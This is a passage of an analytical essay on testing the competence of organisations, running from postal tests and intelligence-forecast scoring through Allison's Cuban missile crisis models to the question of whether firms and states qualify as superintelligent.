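To explain the differences, Chong and colleagues estimated how many misaddressed letters each country returned per postal worker, assuming that such letters make up the same share of the post everywhere. Countries did much better if their postcode databases listed street names, so that a sorting machine could detect a false street name at once. They also did better if experts said the government hired officials on merit rather than for political connections. Paying officials more than other people made no clear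 difference.

Countries with well-managed private firms also returned more letters. Chong and colleagues take this to mean that post offices and firms need many of the same things. That is plausible, but the result also shows how hard it is to judge a government separately from its country. They cite a study by Efraim Benmelech and Nittai Bergman in which the countries that returned more letters also used aircraft more efficiently, whether or not the state owned the airline. The number of letters returned may partly reflect how rich or well educated a country is. When Chong and colleagues allowed for income and college education, the link between management and returned letters weakened and sometimes disappeared, and they don't claim to have shown that good management was the cause.

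The researchers found that less corrupt and more accountable governments return more letters than others at the same level of income. If poor countries ignored the letters because they had better priorities than returning unimportant mail to America, we would expect the opposite. The researchers also note that America pays for the return.

The test measures whether an organisation reliably carries out a known instruction when nobody seems to be checking. This ability belongs to the post office more than to anyone in it, since one conscientious sorter couldn't return letters from five cities. But the convention already specified what to do, so the task involves hardly any problem-solving, and a government could return every letter and still be unable to handle a banking crisis.

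### Scoring a government's forecasts

Governments employ thousands of people to forecast the actions of other countries. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that critics of American intelligence may be generalising from a few notorious failures. Nobody can tell whether the critics are right, because the agencies don't systematically score their own estimates. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, by Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, reports that many people in the agencies resist scoring and prefer to evaluate analyses by critical review. This is closer to design inspection than to a behavioural test, and reviewers who share a report's mistaken assumptions will probably approve of its reasoning.

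Vague language makes scoring harder. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* repeats a story about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Military planners thought the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy apparently thought the odds were better than that.

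An intelligence unit in Canada used numerical probabilities in its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from its reports between 2005 and 2011 and had experts find out what had happened. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, identifies the unit as the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and says the forecasts came from two teams that covered the Middle East and Africa. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two unnamed countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

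The Brier score for this forecast is its squared error, which is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if there is no war and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if there is one. Lower scores are better, so the analyst does much better without a war.

| Stated chance of war | Score if no war | Score if war | Average score if the true chance is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
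| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column shows why the score rewards honesty. An analyst who believes that the chance is 10 per cent expects to do best by saying so. (Some studies add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure in the table, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

The Canadian forecasts scored 0.074 on average, and 94 per cent of them were on the right side of even odds. If the analysts had always given the events' overall frequency as the probability, they would have scored 0.240. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen. The analysts were generally too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

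Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they were worded too loosely to tell whether they had come true. They also left out forecasts without numbers. When they added either group back using rough estimates, the average was still below 0.10.

These results are far better than those the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found among political experts. His best forecasters accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the Canadians. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that the comparison was unfair because Tetlock's experts had often looked five years ahead or more, while 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. The questions may also have been easy, since more than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which an analyst gets only by being nearly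 certain and right.

Tetlock and Mellers compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it changes little from day to day, and in St Louis, where it varies. Suppose it rains on 5 per cent of days in one city and 30 per cent in another. Forecasters who always state those percentages will score about 0.05 in the first city and 0.21 in the second, though neither can tell which days will be wet. Mandel and Barnes adjusted for how often the events happened overall, but this only partly solves the problem. If half the questions have an obvious "yes" and half an obvious "no", the overall rate is 50 per cent, which makes easy questions look as hard to predict as coin tosses.

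A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. These forecasts were also accurate. The reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest, which the researchers took as evidence that the accuracy wasn't just due to easy topics. This evidence is fairly weak, since an important question can have an obvious answer.

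A low average score can also hide a failure to warn. Suppose an agency puts the chance of an invasion at 2 per cent every month for fifty months, and the invasion comes in the last month. The agency's average score is about 0.02, which is excellent, but the government had no more warning in that month than in any other. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about an analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict World War III.

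### Did outsiders beat the intelligence agencies?

A better way to allow for difficulty is to give other people the same questions. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between teams of researchers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited forecasters from outside the agencies and called the best 2 per cent superforecasters. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants and found that those who did well tended to keep doing well, so their success wasn't just luck.

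People often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent, even though the analysts could read secret material. The claim first appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, David Ignatius's Washington Post column of 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average analyst with access to intercepted messages. The next year, Tetlock and Mellers repeated the claim with the word "reportedly" and cited his column. They added that the tournament cost $5 million a year, while the intelligence agencies cost more than $5 billion a year. That comparison is unfair because most of the agencies' money doesn't pay for forecasts.

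People now usually support the claim by citing an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project with the agencies' internal prediction market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. In that market, analysts traded shares that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a probability. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market. They also point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. The finished comparison therefore can't have been his source, though he may have seen earlier results.

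Goldstein and colleagues tested superforecasters together with ordinary volunteers, not by themselves. The best method combined both groups' forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. It might turn a pooled forecast of 70 per cent into 85 per cent. This adjustment makes sense if people have different pieces of evidence that point the same way, because together they have better reason for confidence than any one of them alone.

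*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, finds that part of the gap probably comes from how the forecasts were combined. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market like the analysts', the two markets did about equally well. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the agencies' market. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the best method after seeing the results, although several other methods were almost as accurate.

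So the study is weak evidence that secret information is useless or that amateurs know more than professionals. A commenter on the review adds that many analysts may have been answering questions outside their own field. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble.

The result looks worse for the agencies if we judge them as organisations, because how an organisation combines its members' opinions is part of the organisation. Similarly, three ministers with fixed opinions could decide to build a flood barrier or not, depending on the voting rule they used. The agencies seem to have had people who could forecast about as well as the volunteers, but a less accurate way of combining their forecasts.

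Intelligence agencies' ordinary reports are harder to judge. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked five analysts to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities that the reports implied. The prediction market was more accurate than these estimates. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found that the five analysts' own forecasts, made individually, were as accurate as the market. Analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also tended to give more accurate estimates of what the reports implied. Stastny and Lehner may therefore have measured the analysts' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

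Accurate forecasts help a government only if it uses them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that the American intelligence agencies have struggled to work crowd forecasts into their analysis. Perry World House (2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council planned to try crowd forecasting again. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes the British government's internal website for scoring officials' forecasts. We would have to test a government's decisions as well to find out whether such forecasts improve them.

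### The missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies advised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because that would not fit its past practice or policy. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

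*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), by the political scientist Graham Allison, describes three ways of explaining what the American and Soviet governments did during the crisis. The first treats each government as one rational person choosing the best means to its ends, which is Dennett's intentional stance applied to a state. The second treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. The third treats them as the result of bargaining between officials who want different things, so a government may do something that none of the officials would have chosen.

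The blockade fits all three accounts:

- *Rational choice.* A blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack, and it gave Khrushchev time to back down.
- *Organisational routine.* The Air Force had told Kennedy that it couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Allison thought that this answer depended partly on existing plans for a much larger attack than the one Kennedy's advisers had in mind.
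- *Internal bargaining.* The military chiefs wanted an attack. Kennedy's brother Robert and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against one, and enough of the others could accept a blockade.

Someone who knew only that American ships had surrounded Cuba couldn't tell which account was right, and each could be part of the truth.

The accounts give different predictions about the missile sites. The Soviet Union had taken great trouble to ship the missiles secretly, so a rational agent would presumably have hidden the sites as well. But the crews left the sites without camouflage and laid them out much as they did at home, which helped American analysts to recognise them. Allison argued that the organisation building the sites had never built any abroad and followed its usual procedures, which didn't include camouflage because nobody had needed it inside the Soviet Union. Anyone who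 knew this beforehand could have predicted that the sites would be visible. The crews were able to hide the sites, since they began to do so after Kennedy announced the discovery.

A defender of the rational account could reply that Soviet leaders cared more about speed than concealment, or even wanted the Americans to find the missiles. But with one event and no independent evidence of the goal or routine, we can explain almost any action by choosing a suitable goal or routine afterwards. The organisational account is more convincing here because the Americans had learned the routine by repeatedly observing how Soviet crews built missile sites in the Soviet Union. Although this knowledge came from observing the organisation's behaviour, it counts as inside knowledge when we judge the Soviet government as a whole.

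The outcome of the Cuban missile crisis doesn't show how good Kennedy's government was at handling crises. Kennedy reportedly thought that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. If he was right, a government that made equally good decisions could easily have ended up in a nuclear war, and a more reckless one might have avoided it by luck. We can judge how well a government handles post, tax cases or short-range forecasts by its behaviour alone, because it deals with thousands of them and somebody can check the results. To judge how well it handles crises, an examiner would need to know who was advising the leaders, what the advisers had left out and which plans the armed forces had ready. The examiner could also put the same officials through many simulated crises, though they would know that no lives were at risk.

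## Are today's firms and states superintelligent by these tests?

An aircraft maker can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do in a lifetime. But the same company could probably not write a better poem than its most gifted employee could alone. Whether the company counts as superintelligent depends on how a test weighs these two kinds of task. The question interests people who study AI because, if firms are superintelligences, we already have centuries of experience living with them.

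### Judging firms by their own goals

People who answer yes usually argue first that economists can predict firms' behaviour by treating them as having preferences. They add that a large firm has far more optimisation power than one person, since it can bring about much rarer outcomes. For example, phone companies build working telephone networks, although almost no arrangement of metal, plastic and glass is one. If we count a firm's computers as part of the firm, its thinking can also extend beyond its employees' brains. It can improve that thinking by spending its income on analysts, software and AI research.

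The obvious objection is that firms' abilities are too narrow. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and firms are not usually the best at composing music, writing novels or proving theorems. An oil company can find and drill wells far better than any individual, but it may have nobody who can compose music.

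Defenders of the firm reply that we should judge a system only on the skills its goals require. On this view, an oil company's lack of musical skill doesn't count against it, because music wouldn't help it sell oil.

This makes the test far too easy, because the narrower a system's goals are, the more easily it passes. A chess engine needs only one skill to reach its goal, and it has that skill to a superhuman degree, so by this rule it would be a superintelligence. A thermostat might qualify too, since it keeps a room at twenty degrees more reliably than a person adjusting the radiator by hand.

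The reply is still partly right. A visitor who refuses to speak deserves credit for what she could say, and an oil company should get credit for the music it could produce if it wanted some. It can afford to hire a composer, or an expert in almost any other field, so its capacity is very broad. But the composer would write about as well for the company as she does on her own. Hiring lets a firm match the best people it can find, while Bostrom's definition requires it to greatly exceed them.

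### Profits and lifespans

The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West analysed data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as companies grow. West associates this with bureaucracy. The average modern corporation lasts only 40 to 50 years. Sceptics take both facts as signs that organisations gain little intelligence by getting bigger.

A company's total ability can grow a great deal while its profit per employee falls. Suppose that profit is proportional to the number of employees raised to the power 0.9. A company that takes on ten times as many people then makes about eight times as much profit, which is about a fifth less per employee. Computers often behave similarly. Doubling the number of processors in a cluster usually gives less than double the speed, but large clusters are still considered powerful.

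The largest firms make tens of billions of dollars in profit a year, much more than anyone could earn working alone. This is good evidence of power but weaker evidence of intelligence, because part of the profit comes from factories, patents and brands the firms already owned. Judging firms' intelligence by their profit would repeat the mistake in Patel's first definition, which made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

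Companies' short lives are hard to interpret as well. A firm that accepts a generous takeover bid disappears, but its owners may have got what they wanted, and its staff and methods may survive inside the buyer. Firms also compete mainly with other firms, so one that fails may still be more capable than an individual person. In a knockout chess tournament for 64 grandmasters, 63 lose, but any of them would beat an ordinary player.

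### Speed, quality and numbers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

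AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, applies these tests to corporations and concludes that they don't have speed superintelligence, because no number of people working together could program an operating system in one minute. A firm can do a lot of work in an hour, but it can't do any one piece of work faster than the person doing it. If a hundred clerks each take three minutes to read a letter, their office reads 2,000 letters an hour, but each reply still takes at least three minutes, and in practice much longer because letters wait to be read.

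Extra people also help less when some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take one person ten years, and she could share out nine years of the work but would have to do the rest one step at a time. With 90 people, the project would take about thirteen months. With 900, it would still take slightly more than a year.

Corporations also lack quality superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, which suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. Nobody can test this, but a simple calculation suggests why adding people might help so little. Suppose the quality of people's ideas about a problem follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a group always adopts its members' best idea.

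| People in the group | Average quality of the best idea |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

Each tenfold increase in the group's size brings a smaller improvement than the last. Real groups will probably do worse than this, because colleagues with the same training tend to have the same ideas, and a manager may not recognise the best one. A committee of strong Go players might well have rejected AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol if one of them had proposed it.

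The calculation applies only to ideas that one person can have alone, not to work that people have to divide, such as designing an airliner. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes a similar distinction, rating corporations as strongly superhuman at cognitive work that they can divide among many people, but at best about as good as a very able human at work that they can't. For example, if a company the size of Microsoft had had to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player but wouldn't have played much better than that person. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a world team whose members chose their moves by voting over the internet.

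One game is weak evidence, and internet voters are not organised like a firm. The Go example also depends on the date. By 2016, the Google-owned company DeepMind had built AlphaGo. If a firm's software counts as part of the firm, DeepMind had become superhuman at Go, although none of its employees had. This took years, but DeepMind could not have done it just by hiring good players.

Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term for something far beyond present organisations. He sets the threshold relative to the abilities of the early twenty-first century, and remarks that humanity today might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. No existing firm or state can qualify, because it would have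 to vastly outperform every existing system, including itself. This definition suits a book about what might be coming, but we can't use it to compare a firm with a person.

### Mistakes that outsiders can name

Yudkowsky argues that firms aren't superintelligent, using the idea of efficiency. The argument appears in the Arbital article on efficiency, which Arbital's index lists under his name, and it goes roughly as follows:

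1. A superintelligence would be efficient relative to people, so they couldn't predict its errors or find better ways to its goals.
2. People can often see that a firm is making a mistake and what it should do instead.
3. So firms are not superintelligences.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about firms by contrasting them with share prices. Someone who claims to predict large changes in share prices is probably mistaken, but someone who says that a company could do 10 per cent better by changing its strategy might well be right. Histories of business describe many obvious blunders, and readers find them believable. He adds that economic theory gives us no reason to expect firms to be efficient. If they were, we could get the best nuclear power plant imaginable just by offering a firm a sufficiently well-designed contract.

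The claim that every superintelligence would be efficient is less secure. Yudkowsky's argument depends on it, but Arbital states the converse, that an agent efficient in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent. A commenter on the article offers a short proof of the claim. By definition, a superintelligence predicts its own errors better than people do, and it corrects any bias it knows about. So if a person could predict one of its errors, it would already have predicted and corrected that error.

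The proof assumes that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors in every domain. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in virtually all domains, so a superintelligence could have a blind spot that people know about. The proof also assumes that an agent will correct an error it knows about, and organisations often don't. Half of a company's engineers may know that a product will fail while the directors keep funding it because they haven't been told. *The UFAI among us*, a blog post that treats corporations as a kind of unfriendly AI, describes them as good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

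### When a chief executive is dismissed

As one example, Yudkowsky says that a company's share price often rises when the company fires its chief executive or abandons some other long-standing mistake that many investors knew about. He doesn't cite any data for this.

Suppose investors think a company is worth $10 billion under its present chief executive and $11 billion under a successor, and they put the chance that the board will dismiss her at 40 per cent. The company's shares will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 = $10.4 billion in total. If the board does dismiss her, they will rise nearly 6 per cent, to $11 billion. The rise shows that investors expect the company to do better without her. It understates the 10 per cent difference between the two valuations because the share price already reflected the chance of her dismissal.

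The example also shows how a share price can be efficient while the company isn't. An investor who is certain that the chief executive is bad can't profit by trading on it, because the price already reflects it. He could buy shares and campaign to remove her, but if he owns 5 per cent of the company, he gets only 5 per cent of the gain, or about $30 million, and may have to pay for the whole campaign. If the campaign costs $40 million, he won't run it, and a mistake that costs the shareholders hundreds of millions can continue even though investors know about it.

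However, a rise doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. The board may have acted as soon as the evidence was clear, in which case it may have been reasonable both to hire her and to keep her until then. The announcement may contain other news, such as that the board is now willing to sell the company. Investors may also be too optimistic about her successor. Finally, people may remember the dismissals that sent shares up and forget the ones that sent them down, perhaps by making investors suspect that the company was in worse trouble than they had thought. To find out how often boards keep chief executives too long, we would need to look at every dismissal, and at similar companies that kept theirs.

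Recording the criticism in advance would be better. Yudkowsky mentions that companies could use conditional markets to choose between courses of action, though most don't. In one such market, trades in a company's shares would count only if the chief executive left by the end of the year; in another, they would count only if she stayed. If the shares cost $110 in the first and $100 in the second, and the board kept her anyway, there would be a dated record of outsiders telling the company that it was making a mistake.

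Even these prices could mislead. If traders thought she would leave only after selling the company for a good price, the $110 would reflect the sale and not the benefit of replacing her.

The field studies of Texas electricity firms and retail chains are stronger evidence than share prices, because economists worked out what the firms could have done instead. Both kinds of firm had possible excuses, but anyone who claims firms are efficient needs a good excuse in every case.

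### Efficient compared with whom?

A reply on AI Impacts accepts that no corporation is efficient relative to the smartest human institutions, such as markets, which combine the knowledge of many more people than a corporation does. It points out that a firm could still be efficient relative to some person or smaller group. This seems right for some of what firms do. A passenger who thinks an airliner's wings are the wrong shape is almost certainly mistaken, like an ordinary player who disagrees with a chess engine, but the passenger may well be right that the airline's website loses bookings.

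He has to be careful even there, because a practice that annoys customers may suit the company. An airline that keeps callers waiting for forty minutes might save more on staff than it loses in ticket sales. He needs to know what the airline is trying to achieve before he calls the long wait a mistake.

Yudkowsky's standard for superintelligence is efficiency relative to all of humanity, which includes the firm's own employees. Whenever a company overrules an engineer who is right, she has found a better way to reach the company's goals than it has, so the company fails the test. To pass, an organisation made of people would have to adopt, on every question, the best suggestion that anyone inside or outside it could make. Prediction markets are meant to do something like this for short-range forecasts, but Arbital says there is no known way to do it for strategy.

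Arbital also suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. It gives no measurements, though the claim is plausible for decisions that a few people make in a meeting. But a company's strategy may also depend on market research, engineering tests and legal advice that no employee could have produced alone, and to that extent the company could do better than any one employee.

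### Five systems compared

States would be better candidates for superintelligence than firms if power were the same as intelligence. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* notes that the US and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. The table compares a large state with four other systems, but its entries are rough judgements because nobody has given all five the same tests.

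| System | Breadth | Speed | Result against the best individual | Mistakes that others can foresee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary person | Most everyday tasks and a few specialised ones | Seconds for a simple answer | Loses in nearly every field | Many |
| Large firm | Almost anything it can hire people to do | Does a lot at once, but may take weeks over one decision | Much better at work it can divide, roughly equal at other work | Common |
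| Large state | Wider still, including courts, armies and currency | Like a firm, but often slower | Much better at running a postal service, unproven at strategy | Common, though people disagree about its goals |
| Stock market | Prices only | Often seconds or minutes to absorb public news | Few investors reliably beat it | Rare in short-term prices of heavily traded shares |
| Chess engine | One game | Less than a second for a strong move | Wins | None that an ordinary player can see |

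The two systems that make the fewest foreseeable mistakes are also the narrowest. Investors can price a company that builds reactors, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody has found a way to make a market design a reactor. A stock market also doesn't clearly meet List's conditions for being an agent, since its prices encode something like beliefs but it has no goal of its own to act on. Firms and states act on a very wide range of matters, but they make mistakes that their own employees and citizens can foresee.

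None of the five combines great breadth with few foreseeable mistakes. Giving a firm a chess engine would improve its chess but not its choice of products, because the firm would still choose them by its usual methods.

### Which tests can we defend?

Firms might count as superintelligent if we judged them only on skills that serve their goals, but then chess engines would count too. Judging firms by total output rewards size more than intelligence, since a thousand people who had never met would also earn more between them than any one person could. Comparing a firm with the same number of equally well-equipped people working separately would correct for size. Many firms would probably still win, which would show that organising people adds something. But a firm could win by a small margin and still fall far short of superintelligence.

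Firms and states don't qualify under Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, which excludes everything that now exists. They also fail if the test is efficiency relative to all of humanity, but a single predictable error is enough to fail that test. A firm that fails it isn't a perfect decision-maker but could still be superintelligent.

Bostrom's general definition is easier to defend, provided the examiner tests what the organisation could do if it tried, with its usual staff, tools and time. By this standard, no present-day firm or state has been shown to be superintelligent, and there are good reasons to think none is. At many tasks that are hard to divide among people, such as playing chess or writing a novel, an organisation does about as well as the best person it can find. A defender of firms could reply that most valuable work can be divided, and that these tasks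 are the few exceptions the word "virtually" allows. But Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and it is hard to argue that any firm or state greatly exceeds the best people at all three.

An examiner can also justifiably report what an organisation does better than any person, and by how much, instead of giving an overall verdict. She could then call an aircraft maker superhuman at designing airliners without implying that it is good at unrelated tasks. This is often more useful than a single verdict, since an airline choosing a supplier only needs to know how well the company designs airliners.

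These judgements could change as firms give more of their hardest thinking to machines. If a firm owned AI systems that were better than its best employees at work that can't be divided among people, it would no longer be limited to the talent it could hire. DeepMind's success at Go showed this for one game. If an examiner gave such a firm a novel mathematics problem and received a proof that no human could have found, the examiner would have to ask whether the firm had contributed anything beyond passing the problem to the machine.
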